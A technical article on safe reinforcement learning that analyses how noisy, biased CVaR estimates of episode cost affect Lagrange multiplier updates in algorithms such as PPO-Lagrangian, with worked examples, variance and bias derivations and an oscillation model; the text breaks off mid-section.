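# Lagrange multiplier updates driven by noisy CVaR estimates in safe reinforcement learning

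## Cost limits, Lagrange multipliers and the worst episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts harmful events such as collisions, and a limit on that cost. A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training algorithm raises when the cost is above the limit and lowers when it is below. Most algorithms compute each adjustment from the average cost of recent episodes. When rare, very bad episodes matter more than the average, an algorithm can instead use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes.

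### The constrained problem

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to every action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. The return R is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the episode cost C is the sum of the cost signal. Both vary between episodes even when the policy stays the same, because the starting layout and the actions are partly random.

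*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of test tasks in which simulated robots incur cost when they enter hazardous areas, touch pillars or knock over fragile objects. An earlier suite, Safety Gym, has a simpler cost rule. By default, each step costs 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran the Safety Gym tasks with 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25, so a policy exactly at the limit does something unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average.

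With d for the cost limit and E for the average over episodes, the standard problem is

maximise E[R] over policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Formal definitions often discount later steps, giving them less weight in both sums. Here C is the undiscounted total, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) also used to adjust their multiplier in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

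Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a fixed penalty for every unsafe step because a designer who wants a cost of at most 25 cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further cuts in cost bring no useful gain, and a limit expresses that directly.

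### The multiplier as a price on cost

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective by means of a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(policy, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d).

We choose the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows, so that policy cannot be optimal. If a policy stays strictly below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where the penalty vanishes.

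At the solution, λ is the extra mean return gained from one more unit of allowed cost. To see why, let F(c) be the best mean return that any policy reaches at mean cost c. For a given λ, training maximises F(c) − λ(c − d) over c, and where F is smooth and concave, the maximum is where the slope of F equals λ. The correct multiplier is therefore the slope of F at c = d.

Suppose the return at cost c is F(c) = 10√c, which has slope 5/√c. At the limit d = 25 the slope is 1, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the return is 50. If λ is 0.5 instead, the agent settles at c = 100, four times the limit. If λ is 2, the agent settles at c = 6.25 with a return of 25, losing half the return by staying further below the limit than required. The correct λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged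 but multiplies the correct λ by the same constant.

Real tasks have no known formula for F. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks by training agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each. The shape of the curve differed between tasks. On a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, return fell steeply once the allowed cost dropped below about 20 and hardly changed above that. The λ needed to meet a cost limit depended on the task and the limit, and results varied a good deal between seeds. Even after the sweep, the λ chosen for a limit of 25 on the circling task gave a mean cost of 4.75. Such a sweep takes too much computation for routine use, so most algorithms adjust λ during training.

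### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training policies. It keeps learning stable by limiting how far one update can shift the probabilities of actions. Spoor and colleagues describe PPO as the most widely used base for Lagrangian methods in practice. PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to it.

1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per round, which is 30 episodes.
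2. The algorithm averages the costs of those episodes to estimate E[C].
3. It moves the multiplier by the plain update, λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (estimated mean cost − d)), where K_I is a small positive gain.
4. It updates the policy on a combined score for reward and cost, using the new λ.

The rule in step 3 follows from the Lagrangian. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(E[C] − d), so a step that lowers L raises λ when the expected cost is above the limit d and reduces λ when it is below. The max keeps λ from going negative. The number in brackets, the estimate minus the limit, is the constraint signal. If λ = 1, K_I = 0.02, d = 25 and the 30 episodes have an average cost of 40, the signal is 15 and λ rises by 0.3 to 1.3. Control engineers would call this rule integral control because λ is a running total of past signals.

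Step 4 relies on advantages. The reward advantage A_R of an action is how much more return it leads to than the policy's average from the same state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost. Two learned predictors, the critics, supply the averages. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy on

A = (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ).

*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for Safe Policy Optimization, the algorithm library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium, shows this as two lines of code, a subtraction and a division. The division scales the whole objective by a positive number, so it changes the size of the step but not which policy is best. At λ = 9, the undivided score would put weight 1 on reward and 9 on cost, and Stooke and colleagues warn that a combined gradient this large can change the policy too much at once and destabilise learning. After division the weights are 0.1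 and 0.9, and they sum to 1 at any λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weight on cost λ/(1 + λ), which rises from 0.5 to 0.67 as λ goes from 1 to 2, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 as λ goes from 9 to 10. When λ is already high, even large changes in it barely affect what the policy learns.

The meaning of a given λ depends on the implementation. FSRL, another open-source library, rescales the reward and cost advantages separately to mean zero and unit spread in each batch before combining them. Spoor and colleagues scale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so that the two balance at λ = 1. In both cases λ is a weight on rescaled quantities, so the same value need not have the same effect in different codebases. The starting value and the gain also matter. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a third library, OmniSafe, warns that large settings may bring low reward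 and small ones may leave the limit broken.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

The tail fraction α is the share of episodes counted as the worst, for example 0.1. The value-at-risk ν is the smallest cost z such that at least a share 1 − α of episodes have cost z or less. When costs vary continuously, exactly a share α of episodes have a cost above ν. CVaR is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes.

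For example, suppose ten episodes have sorted costs of 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 60 and 100, with a mean of 25. For α = 0.2, the value-at-risk is 25 because eight of the ten episodes cost 25 or less. CVaR is the mean cost of the worst two episodes, (60 + 100)/2 = 80. For α = 0.1, the value-at-risk is 60 and CVaR is 100.

Sorting works for a finished batch of episodes. For training, it helps to have CVaR as an ordinary average, and Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied such a formula in 2000. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built their algorithms on it. With α as the tail fraction it reads

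CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }.

Here ν is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average excess above it, counting episodes below it as zero. Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(C > ν)/α. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction α of episodes lie above ν and rises once fewer do, so its minimum is at the value-at-risk. When exactly a fraction α lies above ν, the average excess equals α × (tail mean − ν). Dividing by α and adding ν gives the tail mean, which is CVaR.

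For the ten episodes and α = 0.2, the formula gives these totals:

| Trial ν | Average excess | Excess ÷ 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 85 | 95 |
| 25 | 11 | 55 | 80 |
| 40 | 8 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 80 | 2 | 10 | 90 |

The minimum is flat from ν = 25 to ν = 60 because no episode has a cost between those values, and the value-at-risk is the left end, 25. Every other ν gives a total above 80, so a badly placed threshold overstates the tail cost, at least when the averages are exact. An algorithm can learn ν by gradient descent alongside the policy. The formula also works when the tail is not a whole number of episodes. With 25 episodes and α = 0.1, the tail is two and a half episodes, so the third-worst episode counts for half.

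Papers disagree about what α means. Chow and colleagues define it as the confidence level, so 0.9 refers to the worst tenth, and their formula divides by 1 − α. But the same paper describes CVaR in words as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, which fits the other convention, where α is the tail fraction. Ray and colleagues, citing that work, also use α for the tail fraction. Entering 0.1 into a formula written for confidence levels gives the mean of the worst nine tenths, which for the ten episodes is 250/9, or about 28, instead of the intended 100. From here on, α always means the tail fraction, and results from papers that use confidence levels are converted to match.

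### Equal means, unequal tails

Suppose two policies have a mean cost of 25. Under policy A, every episode has a cost of 25. Under policy B, nine in ten episodes have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 250, which means unsafe contact for a quarter of a 1,000-step episode. Both policies satisfy a limit of 25 on mean cost, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR is 25 for A and 250 for B.

No wider gap is possible at that mean. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so the worst share α contributes α × CVaR to the mean and the remaining episodes contribute at least zero. It follows that E[C] ≥ α × CVaR, and since the worst episodes cannot be cheaper than the average,

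E[C] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[C]/α.

Policies A and B are at the two ends of the range that the inequality allows. By the same inequality, a designer who limits only the mean would have to lower that limit to 2.5 to guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1. This would rule out policy A, whose tail is acceptable.

Limiting the value-at-risk does not solve the problem either. Policy B's value-at-risk at α = 0.1 is 0 because 90% of its episodes have zero cost, and it would still be 0 if the bad episodes had a cost of 1,000 each. Value-at-risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond the threshold, which Chow and colleagues give as a reason to prefer CVaR.

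### The plain update with a tail signal

The tail version of the problem is to maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(C) ≤ d. Its Lagrangian is E[R] − λ(CVaR(C) − d), and λ is now the price of a unit of tail cost. The plain update keeps its form:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (estimated CVaR − d)).

Chow and colleagues use this rule, but compute the estimate from the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression at the current learned ν and cap λ at a maximum value. They prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under conditions that include updating λ more slowly than the policy and the policy more slowly than ν.

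With d = 25 and K_I = 0.02, the mean signal for the ten episodes is 0, so λ does not change. The CVaR signal at α = 0.2 is 55, which raises λ by 1.1. Much of that difference arises because a limit of 25 is much stricter for the worst fifth of episodes than for the average, and a designer who moved to CVaR would probably raise d. Raising d to 80 would bring this batch's CVaR signal back to 0, but that signal would still be less steady than the mean signal. If the worst episode's cost had been 60 instead of 100, the mean would have fallen by 4 and CVaR by 20. A change to one episode inside the tail moves CVaR 1/α times as far as it moves the mean. That is five times as far here and ten times as far at α = 0.1, where a batch of 30 episodes has only three in the tail.

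Researchers chose the usual gains, caps and damping terms for λ while working with average cost. CVaR estimates are noisier and usually biased. When the same rule uses them, does λ still settle near the right value, or does it oscillate, overshoot, or drop to zero while the worst episodes are still over the limit?

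## How noisy and how biased a CVaR estimate is

An algorithm cannot observe the true CVaR of its policy, so it estimates the value by averaging the costs of the worst αN episodes in a batch of N. With N = 30 and α = 0.1, that is three episodes, and another batch from the same policy would contain three different ones. The error in this estimate has two parts, noise and bias. Noise is the spread of the estimate between batches, expressed as a variance or, in units of cost, a standard deviation. Bias is the gap between the estimate's average over many batches and the true CVaR.

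### The variance of the estimate

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the variance in a few steps. If the algorithm knew the true threshold ν, its estimate from N episodes would be

ν + (1/(αN)) × the sum over episodes of max(C − ν, 0).

In practice the algorithm estimates the threshold ν from the same batch. In a large batch this hardly changes the variance, which stays close to Var[max(C − ν, 0)]/(α²N). The CVaR formula is flat at its minimum, so a small error in ν has a much smaller effect on the estimate.

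Call the excess X = max(C − ν, 0), the tail mean above the threshold m = CVaR − ν, and the variance of cost within the tail s². X is zero with probability 1 − α. With probability α it is positive, with mean m and variance s². Then

E[X] = αm and E[X²] = α(s² + m²), so
Var[X] = α(s² + m²) − α²m² = α[s² + (1 − α)m²].

Dividing by α²N gives

variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ [s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − ν)²] / (αN).

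The first term comes from differences among the bad episodes, and the second from random variation in how many of them the batch contains. In a batch of 30 episodes, the number above the true threshold averages three with a standard deviation of 1.6, so one batch may have one such episode and the next five.

*Variance of the CTE Estimator* (Manistre and Hancock, 2005) derives a large-sample variance formula for this estimator and reports that the formula also works well for finite samples. CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is an actuarial name for CVaR. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, with a spread that depends on the variance of the same excess X.

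The variance of a mean cost is Var[C]/N. The values of X for any two costs are no further apart than the costs themselves, so Var[X] cannot exceed Var[C]. In large samples, the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate is therefore at most 1/α times that of the mean, or ten times at α = 0.1. It is close to this bound when almost all the variation in cost lies in the tail. It can also be smaller than the standard deviation of the mean, for instance when the worst episodes all have nearly the same cost.

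### Exponential costs with a mean of 10

Suppose episode cost follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, so that P(C > c) = e^(−c/10). The threshold at α = 0.1 is ν = 10 ln 10 ≈ 23.0. When an exponential cost exceeds a threshold, the excess has the same distribution as the cost itself, so the mean excess is 10, the tail variance is 100, and the true CVaR is 23.0 + 10 = 33.0.

For N = 30 the large-sample formula gives (100 + 0.9 × 100)/3 = 63.3, a standard deviation of 8.0. Exponential costs also allow an exact answer. The average of the worst three episodes equals the fourth-highest cost plus the average excess of the three above it. The fourth-highest cost is a sum of independent gaps between neighbouring sorted costs, with means 10/30, 10/29 and so on up to 10/4. Therefore

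average estimate = 10 × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/30) + 10 = 21.6 + 10 = 31.6,
variance = 100 × (1/16 + 1/25 + … + 1/900) + 100/3 = 25.1 + 33.3 = 58.4.

The CVaR estimate has a standard deviation of 7.6, compared with 10/√30 = 1.8 for the mean cost of the same 30 episodes. With K_I = 0.02, this noise makes λ move randomly by about 0.15 per round when the plain update uses CVaR and 0.04 when it uses the mean. Part of the difference is due to scale, since CVaR is 3.3 times the mean here. Relative to the quantity being estimated, the noise is 23 per cent for CVaR and 18 per cent for the mean.

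The same calculation for other batch sizes, always at α = 0.1, gives:

| Episodes N | Average CVaR estimate (true value 33.0) | Standard deviation of CVaR estimate | Standard deviation of mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.3 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 31.6 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 32.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 32.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

By the large-sample formula, an algorithm would need about 570 episodes to estimate this CVaR with the same standard error as it gets for the mean from 30.

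### Why the estimate is too low on average

Every row of the table has an average below 33.0, and exponential costs are not the reason. Write H(ν) for the Rockafellar–Uryasev total at a trial threshold ν, and H_N(ν) for the same total computed from a batch. For any fixed ν, the average of H_N(ν) over many batches is H(ν). Averaging the worst αN episodes gives the same result as minimising H_N over ν. In each batch the minimum is no higher than the value of H_N at the true threshold. Averaging over batches,

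E[min over ν of H_N(ν)] ≤ E[H_N(true ν)] = H(true ν) = CVaR.

The minimisation picks the threshold that gives the lowest value on the sampled batch, so on average the estimate is at most the true CVaR. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) writes the estimator in this minimum form and describes it as "biased, but consistent", meaning that the bias disappears as N grows.

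For exponential costs the bias is close to −10(1 − α)/(2αN), so it shrinks like 1/N while the noise shrinks like 1/√N. At N = 30 the bias is −1.4, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.6. But λ adds up signals over hundreds of rounds, which partly cancels independent noise but leaves a constant bias in place, so a policy can settle with its true CVaR above the limit. The estimate is also skewed. In the exponential example, roughly six batches in ten give a value below the true CVaR, and some of the others give values far above it.

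The bias can be much larger when harm is rare and severe. Policy B from the earlier comparison has a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and zero otherwise, so its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 250. The estimate from a batch of 30 episodes is correct only if at least three of them are bad, which happens 59 per cent of the time. Otherwise, zero-cost episodes fill the remaining places in the tail. The estimate averages 197, and it is zero in about one batch in 24 because the batch contains no bad episodes.

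Setting the threshold in advance changes the bias. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) analyses an estimator that averages the costs above such a threshold. Its bias is exactly minus the true tail mean times the probability that no sample exceeds the threshold. With exponential costs and a threshold of 23.0, that probability is 0.9^N for N episodes, so the bias is −11.5 for ten episodes, −1.4 for 30 and less than 0.001 in size for 100.

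Using a fixed ν in the Rockafellar–Uryasev total instead biases the estimate upward, because the mean of H_N(ν) is H(ν), which is never below CVaR. Chow and colleagues rely on the same inequality when they replace the CVaR limit with a limit on H(ν). If an algorithm held ν at 15 in the exponential example, its estimate would average 15 + 100e^(−1.5) = 37.3, which is too high. An algorithm that learns ν slowly can therefore overstate tail cost where sorting the batch would understate it.

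### How many episodes each round supplies

Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes per round for their simpler robots, and more recent work does not always collect more. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven algorithms, including a version of PPO that weights the costliest rollouts (a rollout is the stretch of experience collected before an update). Its later runs used rollouts of 1,024 steps, about one episode of the standard length, and some earlier runs used 256. At its tail fraction of 0.05, a batch needs 20 rollouts for the tail to contain one whole rollout. The total cost of a 256-step rollout, about a quarter of an episode, is also weak evidence about the worst complete episodes.

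When N is no larger than 1/α, the estimate is the highest cost in the batch. Hou and colleagues note that this applies to their own evaluation, which ran each trained policy for 20 episodes and used a tail fraction of 0.05. For exponential costs with mean 10, the true CVaR at that fraction is 40.0, but the highest of 20 costs averages 36.0. Averaging over five training seeds, as they did, would reduce the noise in this estimate but not the 10 per cent shortfall. Test results can therefore understate tail cost for the same reason that training estimates do.

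### Published error bounds

Bounds that hold for any cost distribution tend to be loose. If no episode can cost more than C_max, the excess is at most C_max and is positive in a share α of episodes, so the variance of the estimate at the true threshold is at most C_max²/(αN). For 1,000-step episodes with a maximum cost of 1 per step, a batch of 30 and α = 0.1, this allows a standard deviation of 577, compared with 7.6 in the exponential example. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) notes that a bound for bounded costs already existed and adds separate results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed costs without an upper limit. The safe RL tasks here have a maximum episode cost, but it is so far above typical costs that a bound based on it is of little use for choosing a gain.

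The policy update has a similar problem, because it relies on the same few tail episodes as the λ update to estimate the gradient of CVaR, which describes how changing the policy raises or lowers tail cost. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, observe that this gradient estimate is biased because the threshold from a finite batch is biased, although the estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows. Hou and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of such an estimate is at most a constant divided by αN, but their proof takes the true threshold as known. They describe the practical version, which uses a threshold from the batch, as "generally biased".

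Extreme-value methods try to estimate CVaR more accurately from a small number of tail samples. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold, then compute CVaR from the fitted distribution. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects this method for two sources of bias and reports large improvements over the plain sample average on heavy-tailed data. Three tail episodes in a batch are too few to fit the distribution, so a safe RL algorithm would have to pool episodes from several rounds or lower the threshold.

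### The Gaussian formula

If episode cost followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no sorting would be necessary, because

CVaR = μ + κσ, where κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α.

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction α of the area to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. The factor κ is 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 1.65 at α = 0.125.

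Kim and Oh (2022) use this formula in *TRC*, an algorithm that has no multiplier. It limits the size of each policy step and enforces the constraint directly. One critic learns the expected discounted cost and a second learns its expected square. If the current step costs c and the rest of the episode costs C′, the discounted total is c + γC′ and its square is c² + 2γcC′ + γ²C′², so each step provides a training target for the second critic, as it does for an ordinary one. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2022), also by Kim and Oh, reuses old data for the policy update but recomputes the mean and mean square from 1,000 fresh steps each time.

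The formula is less noisy than averaging the worst episodes because it uses every episode to estimate μ and σ. For 30 exponential costs, its standard deviation is about 6.0, compared with 8.0 for the average of the worst three, both by the large-sample approximation. But the formula also has an error that more data cannot remove. Even with the exact mean and standard deviation, both 10, it gives 27.5 when the true CVaR is 33.0. At a tail fraction of 0.05, it gives 30.6 when the true value is 40.0.

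Skewed costs do not always lower the formula's value. The next table compares four cost distributions with long right tails at α = 0.1.

| Episode cost | Mean | Standard deviation | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 10 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| 250 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 25 | 75 | 250 | 157 |
| 250 in 30% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 75 | 115 | 250 | 276 |
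| 250 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 46 |

Underestimating CVaR is the unsafe error, and the formula does this most when the share of bad episodes is about α. It overestimates CVaR in the third row because costs stop at 250 but the bell curve continues beyond that. In the last row, harmless episodes make up most of the worst tenth and lower the true CVaR.

The size of a possible underestimate has a limit. The tail mean minus the overall mean equals the covariance between cost and membership of the tail, divided by α. That covariance is at most σ√(α(1 − α)), so

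CVaR ≤ μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.1 the right-hand side is μ + 3σ, which the second row of the table reaches exactly.

This affects how to read the TRC results, because Kim and Oh also compute the CVaR of their trained policies from the Gaussian formula. They set α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 on the rate of violations per step, and report that TRC satisfies the constraint in every task. For a four-legged robot they report a mean rate of 0.004 and a CVaR of 0.019, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.009. A distribution with that mean and standard deviation could have a CVaR as high as 0.028, which is above the limit. The constraint may well hold, but confirming it would require the costs of individual episodes.

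In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), an algorithm that learns from stored data and estimates CVaR with a Gaussian formula. They used three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, tail fractions α of 0.1 and 0.2, and ten seeds per setting. They counted how often episodes exceeded the limit, a check that does not depend on the formula. If CVaR is at most 15, no more than a share α of episodes can have a cost above 15. WCSAC met this condition in the simplest task but not in the other two. Jung and colleagues blame the Gaussian formula, whose tail decays at a fixed rate regardless of the actual costs. That explanation fits the second row of the table above, but the experiment did not try another formula in the same algorithm, so a slow multiplier or poorly trained critics could also have contributed.

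### Learned cost distributions

An algorithm can train a critic to predict several quantiles of future cost instead of fitting a Gaussian. These might be the levels that 5, 15 and 25 per cent of outcomes fall below. Jung and colleagues do this and then fit a Weibull curve to the four highest quantiles. In a Weibull tail, P(C > x) = exp(−(x/b)^k), and the learned exponent k sets how fast the tail decays. An exponential cost has k = 1 and a roughly Gaussian tail has k = 2, so the method can represent the running example exactly. Jung and colleagues constrain the quantile and use the fitted tail in the policy update.

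A quantile critic without a fitted tail usually underestimates CVaR when costs are long-tailed, even with perfect training. One of the comparison algorithms in *BCPPO* has 32 quantile outputs and averages those above the 95 per cent level. If each output sits at the middle of an equal slice of probability, as is usual, only two are above that level, at about 95.3 and 98.4 per cent. For exponential costs with mean 10, the exact quantiles at those levels are 30.6 and 41.6, which average 36.1, while the true CVaR is 40.0. The critic has no output above the 98.4 per cent level, where much of the tail cost is. Training error can also raise or lower the estimate.

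An algorithm that predicts a separate distribution for each state and then averages their CVaRs also underestimates the CVaR over all episodes. Suppose half of all starting layouts are easy and always have cost 0, and the other half are hard and always have cost 100. The average of the two CVaRs is 50, but the worst tenth of all episodes have cost 100. The earlier argument about minima applies here too, since each layout gets its own minimizing threshold. TRC avoids this by averaging the mean and mean square over starting states before it applies the Gaussian formula, so differences between layouts count towards the variance.

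### Evidence from training runs

Experiments suggest that noisy CVaR estimates harm training, although none of them isolates the noise. Kim and Oh compared TRC with the policy-gradient algorithm of Chow and colleagues and with CVaR-PPO, a 2022 algorithm by Ying and co-authors that adds a sampled CVaR constraint to PPO. The violation curves of both algorithms fluctuated widely on the two simpler robots, and their scores hardly rose. Kim and Oh attribute this to the variance of the sampled CVaR. But unlike TRC, both algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, so the result cannot separate the effect of noisy estimates from that of badly tuned multiplier updates.

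Hou and colleagues obtained better results with their own sampled-tail version of PPO. On one navigation task, it had a CVaR of 0.05 per step, compared with 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian, at a similar return. The task limited mean cost to 0.65, and the sampled-tail policy averaged only 0.02. This run shows that a policy can perform well with a noisy tail signal when it stays far from the limit, but it doesn't test how well an algorithm can hold a tail cost at the limit.

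Kim and Oh came closest to measuring how the amount of fresh data matters, in their off-policy successor to TRC. They collected 500, 1,000 or 2,000 new steps before each update, with five seeds per setting, and argue that less fresh data means a larger error in the estimated CVaR. As the data increased, the final violation rate fell from 0.0016 to 0.0007 to 0.0006 per step, but total violations during training did not fall steadily (42,945, 45,238 and 39,407). Collecting fewer steps also means updating the policy more often, so the trend in the final rate may have more than one cause.

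## Why the plain multiplier update oscillates

The plain update can oscillate even with exact costs. It changes λ in response to accumulated violations, and the policy takes time to respond to λ, so both repeatedly overshoot their equilibrium values. Noise in the CVaR estimate sustains oscillations that would otherwise die out, and bias in the estimate shifts the level around which they occur.

### The Platt–Barr oscillator

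The standard analysis comes from Platt and Barr's *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), which studied neural networks that minimise a function f(x) while keeping another function g(x) at zero. Stooke and colleagues restated it for safe reinforcement learning, with x as the policy's parameters, f as the negative of the mean return, and g as the constrained cost minus the limit.

With one parameter and continuous time, training follows two equations:

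dx/dt = −f′(x) − λ g′(x)
dλ/dt = K_I g(x).

The first moves the policy downhill on f + λg. The second is the plain update without its floor at zero. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives

d²x/dt² = −[f″(x) + λ g″(x)] dx/dt − g′(x) dλ/dt,

and substituting the second equation gives

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + K_I g(x) g′(x) = 0, where A = f″(x) + λ g″(x).

This equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction. The last term acts as the spring, pulling x towards the point where the cost equals the limit, and A acts as the friction. With many parameters, A is a matrix.

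Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument, where the energy is half the squared speed plus half of K_I g². The energy changes at a rate of −A(dx/dt)², so positive friction A drains it until the motion stops at the limit. This friction comes entirely from curvature in f and g. If both were linear, A would be zero and the swings would never shrink. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, a decoding task with a linear objective, the basic method oscillated without damping. They fixed this by adding a penalty on g², and penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2.0 all worked.

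The multiplier λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle because it is a running total of the cost's deviation from the limit. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is therefore strongest just as the violation ends, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit. In a steady cycle, if the deviation follows cos(ωt), λ follows its integral, which is proportional to sin(ωt) and peaks a quarter of a cycle later. Stooke and colleagues recorded this lag while training a four-legged robot to press buttons.

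### A linear model of the plain update

Close to the solution, straight lines approximate the slopes of f and g well enough to solve the equations. Let x be the policy's deviation from the best policy that meets the limit, in units of mean episode cost, and let λ now be the multiplier's deviation from its correct value. With time in training rounds,

dx/dt = −a x − k λ
dλ/dt = K_I (k x + noise).

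The constant a is the friction, and k is how much the constrained quantity rises when x rises by one. The noise is the error in the estimate, which has standard deviation σ and is drawn anew each round.

Without noise, the two equations combine into

d²x/dt² + a dx/dt + K_I k² x = 0.

Trying x = e^(st) gives s² + as + K_I k² = 0, so

s = [−a ± √(a² − 4K_I k²)] / 2.

If a² is below 4K_I k², the square root is imaginary and x oscillates with a period of 2π/√(K_I k² − a²/4) rounds. The amplitude shrinks in proportion to e^(−at/2). If a² is larger, x returns to zero without oscillating.

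With a = 0.3 and K_I = 0.02, a mean-cost signal produces no cycles, because k is 1 and a² = 0.09 is just above 4K_I k² = 0.08. If the same update instead uses the CVaR of exponential costs at α = 0.1, the CVaR rises from 33.0 to 36.3 when the mean rises from 10 to 11, so k is 3.3 and 4K_I k² is 0.87. The system then oscillates with a period of about 14 rounds. Each cycle is about 12 per cent as large as the one before, so without noise the cycles would soon disappear.

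The condition also quantifies the convergence proofs' requirement that λ change more slowly than the policy. In this model, λ changes slowly enough to avoid cycles when K_I is at most a²/(4k²), which is 0.0225 for the mean signal and 0.0021 for the CVaR signal.

### How far a tail gradient raises k

The gradient of CVaR contains the factor 1/α, which suggests that k is ten times larger at α = 0.1. That is the worst case, because the factor applies only to tail episodes. When the policy changes slightly, CVaR changes by the average change in cost among the worst episodes, and the mean changes by the average over all of them. The value of k is the ratio of the two:

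- If every episode becomes costlier by the same amount, k is 1.
- If all costs grow in proportion, as in the exponential example, k is CVaR divided by the mean, or 3.3.
- If only the worst tenth of episodes become costlier, the tail must rise by 10 to raise the mean by 1, so k is 10.
- If only ordinary episodes become costlier, k is 0, and λ has no effect on that aspect of the policy.

If no episode's cost falls as x rises, k lies between 0 and 1/α. The condition for cycles contains k², so in the third case the largest gain that avoids cycles is 100 times smaller, 0.000225 instead of 0.0225.

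The factor 1/α also makes the policy update noisier, because the few tail episodes each carry ten times their normal weight. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes that the resulting sparse penalty makes the policy harder to optimise. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise CVaR methods for the fragile scaling of gradients that come only from the worst trajectories. Their algorithm instead estimates the mean and variance of cost from the full batch. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) keeps the CVaR constraint but clips the penalty term, because at small α an extreme episode could otherwise produce an unbounded gradient.

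### Noise sustains the swings

Damping would stop the oscillation on its own, but the noise in each CVaR estimate perturbs λ again. Once training settles into a steady fluctuation, the averages of x² and λ² stay constant, and this determines the fluctuation's size.

From the first equation, the average of x² changes at the rate −2a E[x²] − 2k E[xλ]. Setting this rate to zero gives E[x²] = −(k/a) E[xλ].

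From the second equation, the average of λ² changes at the rate 2K_I k E[xλ] + K_I² σ². The last term is the variance of the random step that noise adds to λ each round. Setting the whole rate to zero gives E[xλ] = −K_I σ²/(2k).

Combining the two results,

Var[x] = K_I σ² / (2a).

Noise alone therefore sustains fluctuations with variance proportional to σ², whether or not the noiseless system would cycle. If it would, the noise produces irregular waves of roughly the natural period, which can look like the result of a badly tuned controller even if the gain is reasonable.

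With 30 exponential episodes per round, σ² is 3.3 for the mean and 58.4 for CVaR, so at the same gain the variance of x is 17.5 times larger for CVaR. The constrained quantity deviates from its resting level by kx, so its standard deviation is k times that of x. The table uses a = 0.3 throughout. Its last column divides the gain by k² so that, without noise, the CVaR version behaves like the mean version.

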